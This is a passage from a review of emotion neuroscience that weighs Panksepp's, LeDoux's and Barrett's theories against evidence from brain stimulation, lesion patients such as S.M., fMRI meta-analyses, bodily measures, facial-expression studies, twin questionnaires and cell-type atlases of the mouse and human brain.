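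Newer studies guard against some of these problems. In *Functional Architecture of the Human Insula Revealed by Causal Intracranial Mapping*, the experimenters kept the current below the level that triggers epileptic bursts, sat out of the patient's view, and set up real and sham trials silently. *Causal Mapping of Bodily Awareness and Mesoscale Circuit Organization*, which covers 660 sites in 63 people, excluded any feeling that came with a seizure or did not recur when the experimenters repeated the stimulation.

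Whatever the procedure, however, the patients' brains are not healthy. Years of seizures may strengthen some connections, and a patient whose seizures often begin with fear may feel fear more easily when a current reaches her temporal lobe. That could inflate the 84.4 percent figure. Surgeons also choose the electrode sites, so a region with few electrodes will seem to matter less than it does. A result is more convincing when it appears in people with different illnesses or matches what happens in healthy animals. The bodily effects of stimulating the hypothalamus and amygdala have fairly good support of this kind, but shame evoked by stimulating the hypothalamus does not yet.

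### People without an amygdala

Studies of brain damage can help show whether a person can still have a feeling after losing a structure. A rare disease destroyed both amygdalae of a woman known as S.M. In *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (2011), Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues tried to frighten her. She had told them for years that she hated snakes, but in a pet shop she held one for more than three minutes and asked 15 times whether she could touch a larger one that might bite. She never rated her fear there above 2 out of 10. In a haunted house she led a group of strangers through the dark, poked one of the actors in the head out of curiosity, and rated her fear at 0 throughout.

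She also seemed to feel little fear in daily life. Over three months, a handheld computer prompted her 156 times to rate her feelings using 50 words, and "fearless" got the highest average rating. She had been held up at knifepoint and at gunpoint, and remembered being upset and angry but not afraid. She could still feel other emotions, such as happiness and disgust.

Feinstein and colleagues concluded that the amygdala's role in emotion is specific to fear, but their data suggest it may be slightly broader. In her diary, S.M. consistently gave the lowest possible rating to four words for fear and also to "guilty" and "ashamed". This is one woman's diary, and she may have had nothing to feel guilty about, but her ratings fit the case of the girl who felt guilt when current reached her amygdala.

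They explain her fearlessness as a disconnection. Her cortex can recognise a snake, and her hypothalamus and brainstem can still organise a fear response, but without the amygdala, recognising the snake cannot trigger that response. They predicted that a danger arising inside the body would bypass the amygdala and frighten her.

In *Fear and panic in humans with bilateral amygdala damage* (Feinstein, 2013), three people without working amygdalae, including S.M., breathed air containing 35 percent carbon dioxide, which the body treats as a sign of suffocation. All three panicked. According to the University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal threats* (2013), they gasped and tried to tear off their masks after one breath, and later said the feeling was completely new to them. Many people react to the gas in a similar but milder way.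 In *Carbon Dioxide Inhalation Induces Dose-Dependent and Age-Related Negative Affectivity* (Griez, Colasanti and colleagues, 2007), 64 healthy volunteers inhaled four different concentrations, and the higher ones made them feel worse, in a way that matched the psychiatric definition of panic.

Only three of 12 healthy people panicked in the Iowa experiment, according to Riehl, who wrote the university's announcement. *Subregional Shape Alterations in the Amygdala in Patients with Panic Disorder* therefore suggests that an intact amygdala helps to inhibit panic. That is possible, but the experiment was small. If the amygdala made no difference, there would be about a 4 percent chance that all three patients would be among the six people who panicked.

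The carbon dioxide result rules out the simplest version of the idea that the amygdala produces fear. It also fits a division between learned and innate parts of the brain, in which the amygdala connects what a person sees and hears to older circuits that can work without it. The result is easy to reconcile with Panksepp's theory, because he distinguished panic attacks from FEAR. However, he also linked panic attacks to separation from a parent, and the experiment doesn't show that link.

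LeDoux and Brown predict that losing the amygdala will weaken fear without abolishing it. This fits poorly with S.M.'s visit to the haunted house, where she seemed to feel no fear at all, even though she knew that other people would find it frightening. LeDoux and Brown might reply that she did not see herself as in danger, and she does have great trouble noticing threats. Barrett has to explain how a brain that assembles fear from past episodes could produce such intense panic in people who found it entirely new. She could reply that they had learned the concept of fear from others, or had felt fear as children before the disease damaged the amygdala.

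### Feelings after damage to the insula

Researchers who think the cortex makes feelings often give a leading role to the insula, which receives signals about the state of the body. Some have called it the only source of feelings. *Persistence of Feelings and Sentience after Bilateral Damage of the Insula* (2013) tests this in a patient who lost the insula on both sides to a herpes infection of the brain. His feelings persisted, so the insula is not the only source of feelings.

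Larger injuries also have surprisingly limited effects. Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2016), in *Preserved emotational awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, describe a patient who still felt pain as unpleasant after damage to the insula, anterior cingulate cortex and amygdala. *Preserved self-awareness following extensive bilateral brain damage* (2012) reports that a patient with severe amnesia kept his sense of self after losing much of the insula, the anterior cingulate and the middle of the prefrontal cortex. LeDoux and Brown include the insula and prefrontal cortex in the network that makes a feeling conscious, and they think an emotion needs a self. They can point to these patients' remaining prefrontal and parietal cortex, but each such case leaves less cortex that could explain the preserved feelings and sense of self.

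By contrast, six people who had a stroke in one insula could feel pain but did not show the usual distress. Doctors examined them soon after the stroke, before their brains had much time to adjust. The patients who kept their feelings after insula damage may have recovered with the help of other brain tissue. The insula could therefore contribute a good deal to feelings in a healthy brain without being necessary for them. Panksepp's supporters can't conclude much more than that from these cases, because every patient still had most of their cortex.

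### A puff of air in people and mice

In *Conserved brain-wide emergence of emotional response from sensory experience* (2025), Kauvar, Richman and colleagues in Karl Deisseroth's group at Stanford recorded from inside the brains of people and mice while each received a mildly unpleasant puff of air to the eye. They did not stimulate or damage the brain.

Mice and people both blinked immediately and then kept the eye partly shut for a while. People called the air puffs unpleasant. In mice, the squint built up over a series of puffs and faded slowly afterwards, and the mice also became less interested in rewards. Kauvar and colleagues therefore treated the blink as a reflex and the squint as a sign of an emotional state. Ketamine, a drug that can make people feel detached from their experience, reduced the squint but did not change the blink. People given ketamine still noticed the puffs but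 mostly stopped minding them.

The recordings also had two phases. Activity evoked by the puff spread across most of the brain very rapidly, and slower activity followed. In mice, cells in the PAG tended to respond quickly and briefly, while activity lasted longest in the frontal cortex and some parts of the thalamus. The slow activity accumulated over a series of puffs and took tens of seconds to fade. In both species, ketamine shortened the slow phase but spared the fast one. A simple model of the mouse data reproduced this effect when the time constant of the slow activity was shortened, but not when the strength of the incoming signal was changed.

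If the slow activity in mice corresponds to people finding the puff unpleasant, a brief burst in the PAG is not enough to produce an unpleasant feeling, and Panksepp would need to find lasting activity there. Kauvar and colleagues also found that squinting decreased when they silenced the part of the thalamus that passes touch signals from the face to the cortex, but this may have made the puff harder to feel. They recorded little from the human amygdala, so they could have missed a lasting signal there.

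The human sample is small and selected. Fourteen patients with epilepsy completed the comparable test, and the main analysis included only the seven whose squint shrank on ketamine and recovered afterwards. Selecting these patients was a sensible way to look for the brain activity that goes with the change, but it provides little evidence of how often the change occurs.

The slow activity may not be specific to emotion either. Mice also showed a shorter version of it after a neutral tone, and ketamine shortened this version too. The drug seems to make it harder for the brain to sustain any kind of signal, so emotions would be less likely to outlast the events that caused them.

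## Brain scans, bodily responses, faces and questionnaires in healthy people

Researchers can stimulate the brain only in a few patients, whose brains are already unusual. Studies of healthy volunteers are much larger, but they mostly record an emotion without changing the brain. They can show whether fear and anger differ in the brain, the body or the face, but seldom what causes the difference.

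Most of the brain studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen that follow nerve cell activity by a few seconds. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes, called voxels, and produces one reading for each. In a typical experiment, volunteers look at frightened faces and then at neutral ones, and researchers search for voxels that are more active for the frightened faces.

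### One region for each emotion?

The first reviewers of these experiments hoped to match each emotion with a brain region. *Basic Emotions in Human Neuroscience* describes an early review of 55 studies, which linked fear with the amygdala, sadness with the cingulate cortex, and both joy and disgust with the basal ganglia. A later review of 106 studies also linked fear with the amygdala. It linked disgust with the insula and part of the basal ganglia, and anger with the outer part of the orbitofrontal cortex.

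Lindquist, Wager, Barrett and colleagues (2012) tested the most popular of these pairings in *The brain basis of emotion*. They looked for regions that were consistently active during one emotion and never during any other, but every region that was active during one emotion was also active during at least one more.

The amygdala was more consistently active when people looked at signs of fear in others than when they looked at signs of other emotions. It was not consistently more active when people felt afraid themselves, though it was when they felt disgusted. This gives some support to LeDoux's view that the amygdala detects threats without producing the feeling. But experimenters often evoke emotions by asking people to remember or imagine something, and Lindquist and colleagues found that the left amygdala was unlikely to become more active during such tasks. The amygdala may simply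 respond more to things people see than to things they remember.

These results are strong evidence against a single "fear centre", but much weaker evidence against Panksepp's theory. Three of the four regions in the popular pairings are in the cortex, where he did not put his systems. He also expected the systems to share many of their parts, so his theory allows one region to be active in several emotions. The PAG appeared in the results only for felt sadness. This fits his view that it belongs to PANIC/GRIEF, though the finding rests on a single voxel.

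Vytal and Hamann (2010), in *Neuroimaging Support for Discrete Neural Correlates of Basic Emotions*, had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They pooled 83 studies and found regions consistently active for each of five emotions: fear, anger, disgust, sadness and happiness. They could also tell each emotion from each of the others when they compared them in pairs.

The two reviews conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a region is active in 60 percent of studies of fear, 40 percent of studies of sadness and 20 percent of studies of anger. Vytal and Hamann could use it to tell fear from anger. Lindquist and colleagues would say it is not specific to fear, because it is also active in studies of sadness and anger. Both would be right, but neither result would show what the region does.

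A more recent imaging study, *The neurobiological basis of affect is consistent with psychological construction theory*, compared each emotion with every other across the whole brain and found no voxels specific to any of them. When the experimenters looked only at regions identified in earlier work, the anterior cingulate, which had been linked with sadness, was more active for happiness than for anger. But a test that examines one voxel at a time can easily miss small differences spread across many voxels.

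### Recognising an emotion from a pattern

Researchers use pattern classification to look for differences in brain activity between emotions. They train a computer program on many examples of brain activity, each labelled with an emotion, to find the combination of readings that best separates the labels. They then test the program on examples that were not used in training.

Wager, Kang and colleagues (2015), in *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses*, used a program to identify emotions from the brain activity reported in 148 studies. Barrett was again a co-author. They trained the program on all the studies except one, had it classify which of five emotions the remaining study had investigated, and repeated this for every study. The program was right 66 percent of the time on average, compared with 20 percent for guessing. It did best on fear (86 percent) and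 worst on anger (43 percent). The patterns it used ran through the cortex, thalamus, amygdala, cerebellum and other areas, and no single region or network was enough to identify an emotion.

The program might have been recognising the experimenters' methods rather than the emotions. About 90 percent of the fear studies used visual images, compared with half of the sadness studies, and sadness studies were much more likely to ask people to recall an event. Wager and colleagues found that the type of stimulus alone predicted the emotion 32 percent of the time, and that the program's accuracy fell only to 61 percent when they controlled for how the experimenters had produced the emotion. The methods therefore explain a little of the program's success, but probably not most of it.

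A classifier can tell emotions apart even if the episodes of one emotion have very little in common, so its success doesn't show that each emotion has the distinct brain signature that basic emotion theorists expect. Suppose a brain has eight areas, each either active or inactive. In every episode of fear, two of areas 1 to 4 are active and one of areas 5 to 8. In every episode of anger, one of areas 1 to 4 is active and two of areas 5 to 8. The classifier answers "fear" if more of areas 1 to 4 are active than of areas 5 to 8.

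| Episode | Active areas | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of a snake | 1, 2, 5 | 2 − 1 = +1 | Fear |
| Fear of an exam | 3, 4, 6 | 2 − 1 = +1 | Fear |
| Anger at a driver | 1, 5, 6 | 1 − 2 = −1 | Anger |
| Anger at a friend | 2, 7, 8 | 1 − 2 = −1 | Anger |

The classifier is always right, even though the two episodes of fear share no active area and fear of the snake shares areas 1 and 5 with anger at the driver. If every combination is equally common, the average for fear shows areas 1 to 4 half active and areas 5 to 8 a quarter active, a pattern found in no single episode.

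A basic emotion theorist could reply that all the episodes of fear still share more activity in the first group than in the second, but the classifier can work without this. Suppose that each area in the first group is active in 50 percent of fears and 25 percent of angers, that these percentages are reversed for each area in the second group, and that all the areas vary independently. A classifier using one area would be right about 62 percent of the time. With 40 areas in each group, it would be right about 99 percent of the time, although no area or combination of areas would be active in every episode of fear.

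Wager and colleagues accept this interpretation and describe their patterns as averages over a population of varied instances, which is how Barrett thinks of an emotion category. But a program would also succeed if every episode of fear shared a signature, so its accuracy doesn't favour either view. Their data also can't show whether individual episodes share a signature, because each example was already an average over all the volunteers in a study. Repeated scans of one person could show whether a program trained on her fear of snakes and exams also recognised her fear of heights.

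They also concluded that their results are incompatible with theories that place emotion mainly below the cortex, but the results don't show this. If a circuit in the hypothalamus sends different signals to the cortex during fear and anger, activity in the cortex will differ too. People also have different thoughts when they are afraid and when they are angry, which Panksepp never denied.

The program largely failed to tell pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones, which is awkward for Barrett because she regards pleasantness as a feature of all experience. Wager and colleagues reply that the brain has no separate systems for loud and soft sounds either, and that cells responding to good and bad events may sit side by side in the same structure. This is reasonable, but Panksepp can make the same argument. If a scanner can miss the difference between good and bad because the cells are mixed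 together, it can miss the difference between attack and escape for the same reason.

### Structures smaller than the scanner can resolve

In most scans a voxel is about 3 millimetres wide (27 cubic millimetres). Lee, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Architecture of the Human Hypothalamus*, used a stronger, 7-tesla magnet and voxels 1.1 millimetres wide (about 1.3 cubic millimetres). The table compares both sizes with the structures that matter most to Panksepp and LeDoux.

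| Structure | Approximate volume (mm³) | Number of 3 mm voxels | Number of 1.1 mm voxels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hypothalamus | 1,360 | 50 | 1,019 |
| One nucleus of the hypothalamus | 57 | 2 | 42 |
| One column of the PAG | 29 | 1 | 22 |

(The volume of the hypothalamus comes from the map that Lee and colleagues used. The other two volumes are rough estimates. One assumes 12 nuclei of equal size on each side of the hypothalamus. The other treats the PAG as a tube 10 millimetres long and 6 wide, around a channel 2.5 millimetres wide, and divides it into eight equal columns.)

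A column of the PAG is therefore about as big as one ordinary voxel. The voxel will almost never line up exactly with the column, so its reading will mix signals from the column, its neighbours and the fluid in the channel. The reviews' methods reduce spatial precision further. Lindquist and colleagues counted a location as active if a study reported a peak of activity within 10 millimetres of it. A sphere of that radius has about three times the volume of the whole hypothalamus. Vytal and Hamann also spread each peak over several millimetres before combining the studies.

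Smaller voxels solve only part of the problem. In mice, the part of the hypothalamus that drives attack has about a twelfth of the volume of a 1.1-millimetre voxel, and cells for defence lie right beside it. The human version is larger, but Lee and colleagues note that the nuclei of the human hypothalamus have less distinct boundaries than those of other mammals. If half the cells in a voxel drive attack and the other half drive escape, the voxel may give the same reading whichever half is active.

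A scan that shows no region specific to fear is weak evidence against innate circuits like those experimenters have found in mice. Wager and colleagues say that the brainstem is probably much more important for emotion than their results suggest.

Lee and colleagues, including Barrett, scanned 104 adults at rest and identified four subregions of the hypothalamus by grouping voxels whose activity rose and fell together. Activity in all four correlated more strongly with a network of frontal, midline and insular cortex (about 0.12 on average) than with areas for sensation and movement (about 0.03). The front part of the hypothalamus, which helps control body temperature, had the strongest correlations.

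They suggest that the cortex may be sending the hypothalamus predictions about the body's needs and receiving prediction errors in return, as Barrett's theory holds. But a correlation at rest doesn't show which structure influences the other, and an innate steering system that exchanged signals with the cortex would produce the same result. The study didn't induce emotions, so it can't show whether any of the subregions is involved in fear or anger. The four subregions also didn't match the division between the inner and outer hypothalamus that anatomists see under a microscope, so even this scanner may be missing much of the structure.

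Experiments with approaching threats are more informative about behaviour. In 2007 Dean Mobbs and colleagues had volunteers steer a marker through an on-screen maze while a computer-controlled predator chased it. If the predator caught them, they could receive a painful shock. While it was far away, activity was greater in the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex. As it closed in, activity shifted towards the PAG, and people with more PAG activity reported more dread. In a later experiment volunteers watched a tarantula that seemed to move towards their foot, and the PAG was again among the areas more active when the tarantula was near.

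Fanselow and Pennington would expect this, and it would make sense if people had inherited a circuit for close danger like the one in other mammals. The link with dread could mean that the PAG produces the feeling, or that it only prepares the body while the cortex produces the feeling. Barrett could add that somebody about to be caught needs more energy than somebody with time to plan.

The PAG is also active when there is no danger. In 2024, several of the researchers who studied the hypothalamus reported that the PAG responded while people held information in memory, in a pattern that differed between its columns. Activity in the PAG therefore doesn't establish that a person is afraid. Threat and memory tasks may involve different cells, but an ordinary scan isn't fine enough to show this.

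### Heart rate, sweat and breathing

Psychologists were measuring bodily responses long before they began scanning brains, and they have always disagreed about the results. In 2011 Lench, Flores and Bench pooled experiments that produced emotions in the laboratory and concluded that the results supported distinct emotions. Lindquist, Siegel and colleagues disputed this in a 2013 reply, *The Hundred-Year Emotion War*.

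The largest review, *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018), combined about 200 studies with more than 8,000 participants. Barrett was one of its two senior authors. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much each measure rose above its level before the emotion began. It leaves out results that come from only two groups of participants.

| Measure | Anger | Fear | Disgust | Happiness | Sadness | Neutral task |
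|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.66 | 0.57 | – | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Breathing rate | 1.47 | 0.91 | – | 0.47 | 0.41 | About 0 |
| Brief sweat responses | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

The averages differ. People breathed much faster when angry than when sad, and disgust hardly changed their heart rate. But the sweat responses were almost the same for all five emotions, the ranges of uncertainty overlap a great deal, and nobody could identify an emotion from any one of these measures.

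Studies of the same emotion also disagreed. About 83 percent of the variation between heart rate results for fear, and 65 percent for anger, was beyond what chance differences between samples would explain. Siegel and colleagues tested whether the type of participant, how experimenters produced the emotion or the quality of the recording could account for this, but these explained very little. They think the variation is real and arises because people prepare different actions in different episodes of anger. They may well be right, but they acknowledge that they could not test this directly because few studies recorded the details of the situation.

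They also trained a program to recognise the emotion from all the measures together. It chose among six categories, including the neutral task, and was right in 76 of 241 cases, or 31.5 percent. Always answering "anger" would have been right in 75 cases, so the program did almost no better than one that ignored the data, although it did beat the roughly 17 percent expected from guessing equally among the six categories.

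This result counts against the idea that emotions have bodily fingerprints, but the test was weak. Most studies had recorded only a few of the measures, so the researchers had to estimate more than half the values. Laboratory emotions are also mild, because ethics committees don't let experimenters severely frighten people. Stronger emotions might show clearer patterns, but basic emotion theorists would need evidence of that.

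The bigger problem with using bodily responses to test for a steering system is that separate circuits may need the same response. A mouse needs more blood in its muscles whether it is attacking a rival or running from a rat, so two circuits could both raise its heart rate. Panksepp's criteria did not require each system's bodily changes to be unique. Siegel and colleagues make a strong case that anger can't be recognised from the pulse, but their results provide little evidence about whether attack and escape have separate circuits in the brain.

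### Faces across cultures

The psychologist Paul Ekman argued that people everywhere make and recognise certain expressions, such as the scowl of anger. Researchers on Ekman's side and on Barrett's have tested this by visiting people who had little contact with the outside world, and each side concluded that its findings supported its own view.

In *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, Steven Byrnes explains how this can happen. Ekman mainly argued against the idea that expressions are pure social convention, like words. To refute that idea, a researcher only has to show that people from different cultures agree more often than chance would predict. Barrett mainly argues against the idea that each emotion has one fixed expression, which any less-than-perfect agreement is enough to refute.

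Suppose that villagers hear stories about anger and then choose which of two photographs shows an angry person. They choose the expected photograph 70 times out of 100. By guessing, they would do this well less than once in 20,000 attempts, so the expressions can't be purely conventional. But they also chose the other photograph 30 times, which should not happen if everybody makes and recognises one fixed expression for anger. Both sides can claim success on the basis of the same 100 answers. (The numbers are invented.)

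The design of a test also favours one side or the other. Ekman studied the Fore people of New Guinea with tests like the one above. Such a test can show that expressions are not arbitrary, but the villagers learn from the stories what the experimenter means by "anger", so success doesn't show that they already had the category. Barrett's group asked the Himba people of Namibia to sort photographs of faces into piles. If the piles don't match the English categories, the Himba probably don't divide up faces as English speakers do, but they might still scowl in much the same situations. Someone who sorts the photographs by age or direction of gaze may still see that the people in them are scowling.

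Byrnes compares this with anatomy. One Amazonian people has a word for a stretch of the back that English speakers don't name, though their backs are the same. He acknowledges that the comparison fails in one respect, because naming a part of the back doesn't change it, while someone who expects to cry at a funeral may cry partly because they expect to. Learned concepts can therefore influence expressions even if the movements themselves are innate.

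The two refuted positions are extreme, and refuting them leaves most of the dispute unresolved. Barrett commented on Byrnes's article that he had overstated the view she opposes, and that she also rejects weaker versions of it. The remaining question is why people agree as much as they do. They may have inherited some facial movements along with the circuits that trigger them. Some movements may also be useful to anyone. For example, narrowing the eyes helps a person see a possible threat, and the disgust face may be a good way to get something out of the mouth and nose. These movements could be innate, or each child could learn them.

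Smiling is the strongest evidence that facial expressions of emotion are inherited. Babies born blind smile without having seen anyone do it, and Gamper's patient smiled without a working cortex. Barrett has suggested that the smile may have become a sign of happiness only in the last few centuries, partly because one classicist thinks the ancient Romans did not smile when they were happy. Another classicist, Roland Mayer, disputes this. Even if the Romans had some other sign for happiness, that would not explain why babies born blind smile.

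A smile isn't a reliable sign of happiness, but the evidence supports an inherited circuit for smiling, with triggers that are not random. That is less than Ekman argued for but more than Barrett usually emphasises.

### Questionnaires and twins

Davis and Panksepp also tried to measure the seven systems with a questionnaire, in which people mark how strongly they agree with 110 statements about themselves. It covers six of the systems and omits LUST, partly because people are not always frank about sex.

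Montag, Hahn and colleagues (2016), in *The Role of Nature and Nurture for Individual Differences*, gave a German version to 795 people, most of them twins or other siblings. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that differ between people. If identical twins have more similar scores, genes probably explain some of the differences between people. A simple estimate of heritability, the share of those differences that comes from genes, is:

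heritability ≈ 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

If the correlations were 0.50 and 0.30, heritability would be about 40 percent. Montag and colleagues used a fuller model and found heritabilities ranging from 33 percent for SEEKING to 69 percent for PLAY.

These figures don't show that people inherit a PLAY system. Heritability measures how much of the difference between people is due to genetic differences, not whether they all inherit something. Genes give people two legs, but most people with fewer lost them through accident or illness, so the heritability of the number of legs is low. Nor does a trait's heritability show that it has its own inherited circuit, since Montag and colleagues themselves cite evidence that all human traits are heritable, including many for which nobody has proposed a circuit.

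The scores for FEAR and SADNESS (the questionnaire's name for PANIC/GRIEF) also correlated at more than 0.6. Panksepp separated these systems because different drugs affect them. The correlation is compatible with his view, since both circuits might be sensitive in the same person, but the questionnaire provides no evidence that there are two circuits.

Self-report can't identify the brain circuit behind an emotion, because someone who often worries would give the same answer whether her worry started in the amygdala, the hypothalamus or the prefrontal cortex. To answer, she summarises years of memories, uses a learned concept of worry and compares herself with other people. The questionnaire also includes a scale for spirituality, which its designers do not attribute to any primary emotional system, and people answered it more consistently than the scale for SEEKING.

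## Cell types and what the genome specifies

Researchers can study what the genome builds more directly by examining cells than through twin studies, which can't show whether people inherit a circuit for play or fear. Nearly every cell in a mouse carries the same genes, but each kind of neuron uses its own selection of them. That selection affects which chemicals the neuron releases, which signals it responds to and where its fibres grow.

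### Sorting cells by the genes they use

When a cell uses a gene, it makes RNA copies of it. To sort cells into types, researchers count these copies:

1. They separate a piece of brain into single cells, or into the nuclei of those cells.
2. They attach a chemical barcode to the RNA from each cell, so that they can read all the RNA together and still know which cell it came from.
3. A computer groups cells that use similar genes, then splits each group again until the remaining differences are too small to count.
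4. They look for the same RNA in thin slices of brain, to find out where each type lives.

The number of cell types depends on when researchers stop sorting cells into smaller groups. In *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023) stopped when fewer than three marker genes distinguished two groups. Cells of the same type in this sense have similar gene expression, but they don't necessarily have the same function.

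### Where the types are

Langlieb and colleagues analysed 4,388,420 nuclei from 92 places in the mouse brain and found 4,998 cell types, 97 percent of them neuronal. Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues published *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* on the same day in December 2023. They profiled about 7 million cells, kept the 4 million with good enough data and found 5,322 types, which they grouped into 338 broader subclasses.

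Both teams found the greatest variety in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain. In Langlieb and colleagues' analysis, the midbrain was the most varied region, and the PAG was one of its most varied parts. The table gives Yao and colleagues' figures for the main groups of neurons. The extended amygdala consists of the striatum-like part of the amygdala, the BNST and the BNST's neighbours.

| Group of neurons | Cells sequenced | Subclasses | Types |
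|---|---|---|---|
| Excitatory neurons of the cortex, hippocampus and nearby areas | 1,495,000 | 38 | 517 |
| Inhibitory neurons of the cortex, striatum and pallidum | 611,000 | 52 | 1,051 |
| Hypothalamus and extended amygdala | 295,000 | 73 | 1,404 |
| Excitatory neurons of the thalamus and habenula | 126,000 | 10 | 148 |
| Excitatory, dopamine and serotonin neurons of the midbrain and hindbrain | 180,000 | 84 | 1,431 |
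| Inhibitory neurons of the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum | 186,000 | 75 | 1,040 |

(Some inhibitory types appear in both the second and third rows.)

Yao and colleagues sequenced about eight times as many excitatory neurons from the cortex and its neighbours as excitatory, dopamine and serotonin neurons from the midbrain and hindbrain, but found only about a third as many types among the first group. Sequencing more cells usually reveals more types, so the uneven sampling should have favoured the cortex. Yao and colleagues also think they missed some midbrain and hindbrain types, because large neurons often break when researchers separate the tissue.

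A single area of cortex contains more cell types than many nuclei of the hypothalamus or brainstem. But cortical areas mostly share the same types, whereas each of these nuclei tends to have its own.

Cell types within the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain differ from one another by fewer genes than types within the cortex do, and Yao and colleagues warn that some of their finest groups may not be true types. A stricter rule for splitting cells might therefore lower the hypothalamic count by merging many types, but leave the cortical types unchanged. Counting subclasses instead of types is a rough check, and the difference between midbrain and cortex then shrinks but doesn't disappear.

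### The human hypothalamus

Most of the experiments on attack, parenting and defence used mice, so it matters whether people have the same cells. In *A comprehensive spatio-cellular map of the human hypothalamus*, Tadross, Steuernagel and colleagues (2025) analysed 433,369 nuclei from 11 donors and found 452 cell types. They compared 413 human neuron types with 320 mouse types and matched 68 percent of the human types to a mouse type.

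Some of the mismatch arose because the two datasets covered slightly different tissue. But even in the middle of the hypothalamus, which researchers had sampled well in both species, 30 of 91 human cell types had no mouse counterpart. Matching types can also differ in important ways. For example, some human neurons that help control appetite carry receptors for both leptin and GLP-1 (the hormone that some weight-loss drugs imitate), whereas in mice a separate population carries each receptor.

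*Single-cell genomics reveals region-specific developmental trajectories underlying neuronal diversity* (Herb, Glover and colleagues, 2023) also found extensive similarity between the species. The study sorted adult human neurons into 369 types at its finest setting and 108 at the setting that gave the most stable groups. *A spatial and projection-based transcriptomic atlas of paraventricular hypothalamic cell types* compared one nucleus in detail and found especially close matches among neurons that release hormones.

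The human ventromedial hypothalamus contains 23 cell types at the finest level of classification used by Tadross and colleagues. The oestrogen receptor gene that experimenters used to find the cells that trigger attack in mice is also active there. People therefore probably inherited related cells, though gene activity alone can't show that these cells make a person attack.

### Copying cells and adding new types

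Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, explain the uneven distribution of cell types by dividing the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum. The steering subsystem includes the hypothalamus, brainstem and pallidum (a set of nuclei next to the striatum).

They argue that a learning structure can use the same cells for many purposes, because what it learns depends mostly on its inputs. Visual cortex and language areas, for example, contain very similar cells. Evolution can therefore enlarge such a structure by making more copies of the same cells, and they think this is how the human cortex grew to twice the size of a chimpanzee's in about 6 million years.

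Innate behaviours need more specialised circuits. To swallow, an animal must activate dozens of muscles in the right order, and the brainstem circuit that controls them must also coordinate swallowing with breathing so that food doesn't enter the airway. This circuit would be useless for keeping warm. On this account, each new innate behaviour tends to require new cell types.

Chen and Macosko describe the difference with a power law, which relates the number of types in a region, T, to its number of neurons, N:

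T = c × N^α

Here c is a constant, and the exponent α determines how quickly the number of types rises as regions get larger. Taking logarithms gives log T = log c + α log N, a straight line with slope α.

If a region grew only by copying its existing cells, the exponent α would be 0. If it grew by adding nuclei of the same size, each with the same number of entirely new cell types, α would be 1. An α above 1 means that larger regions have more types per neuron than smaller ones.

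Suppose a region with 100,000 neurons and 50 types becomes 16 times larger. (The numbers are invented.)

| Exponent α | Types afterwards | Neurons per type |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100 | 16,000 |
| 1 | 800 | 2,000 |
| 1.25 | 1,600 | 1,000 |

With an exponent of 0.25, nearly all of a region's growth consists of more cells of existing types. With an exponent of 1.25, a much larger region has fewer cells per type on average. Chen and Macosko put the exponent below 1 for the learning subsystem and above 1 for the steering subsystem.

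The regions compared come from the mouse brain, so the relationship doesn't directly show how any region grew during evolution. The human atlas allows a rough test, and the relationship does not seem to hold across species. A person's hypothalamus is far larger than a mouse's. If it has ten times as many neurons and the exponent is above 1, it should have more than ten times as many types. The comparison by Tadross and colleagues included only about 1.3 times as many. They may well have missed rare human types, but they would have to have missed thousands for the relationship to hold. Specialisation can explain why the hypothalamus has more types than its size would suggest, even if it isn't how the hypothalamus expands from one species to the next.

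The atlas teams also disagree somewhat about how cell types evolved. Yao and colleagues suggest that the lower parts of the brain have changed little because survival depends on them, and that cell types in the upper parts diversified faster. Chen and Macosko think almost the reverse, that evolution keeps adding types to the steering subsystem while the number in learning structures stays much the same. The unmatched human types in the hypothalamus partly support Chen and Macosko's view, although failing to find a match for a type is weaker evidence than tracing the origin of a new one.

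### From cell types to innate circuits

The variety of cells is good evidence that the genome specifies a great deal about the hypothalamus and brainstem. Yao and colleagues found that transcription factors, the genes that switch other genes on and off, identify cell types particularly well. A computer using only 534 of them assigned cells to the right subclass 94 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent using all 8,460 marker genes and 75 percent using 534 random marker genes. Transcription factors also guide embryonic development, so an inherited programme probably produces most of the variety.

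Evidence from before birth supports this. *The cellular and molecular landscape of hypothalamic patterning and differentiation* reports that in mouse embryos 11 to 13 days old, regions of the hypothalamus already differ in which genes they use. In human fetuses, Herb and colleagues detected AgRP, a signal that promotes eating, by the 18th week of pregnancy, so the hunger circuit begins to form long before the first meal.

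The genome specifies the cells of the cortex too. It could lay down useful connections between a small number of cell types, so the repetition of types in the cortex doesn't show that Panksepp was right to think it starts as a blank slate. Specialised cells can still learn. Chen and Macosko accept that the steering subsystem changes with puberty, body fat and social dominance, but they compare this to updating a few settings rather than learning a model of the world.

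A structure can contain many cell types without steering behaviour or learning. The retina, for example, has dozens of specialised types that process images. Much of the variety in the brainstem likewise serves functions such as breathing, moving the face and adjusting the ear. *Experience-dependent flexibility in a molecularly diverse central-to-peripheral auditory feedback system* sorts 45,828 cell nuclei from part of the mouse brainstem into 56 groups, including several types of motor neuron and the cells that send signals from the brain back to the ear. To show that a cell type belongs to a steering system, an experimenter has to activate or silence it and see how this changes what the animal does and learns.

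### Cell types are not emotions

The hypothalamus and extended amygdala contain about 1,400 cell types, and nothing in the atlases groups them into seven emotional systems. Many types may contribute to the same emotional behaviour, and a given type may be involved in several behaviours.

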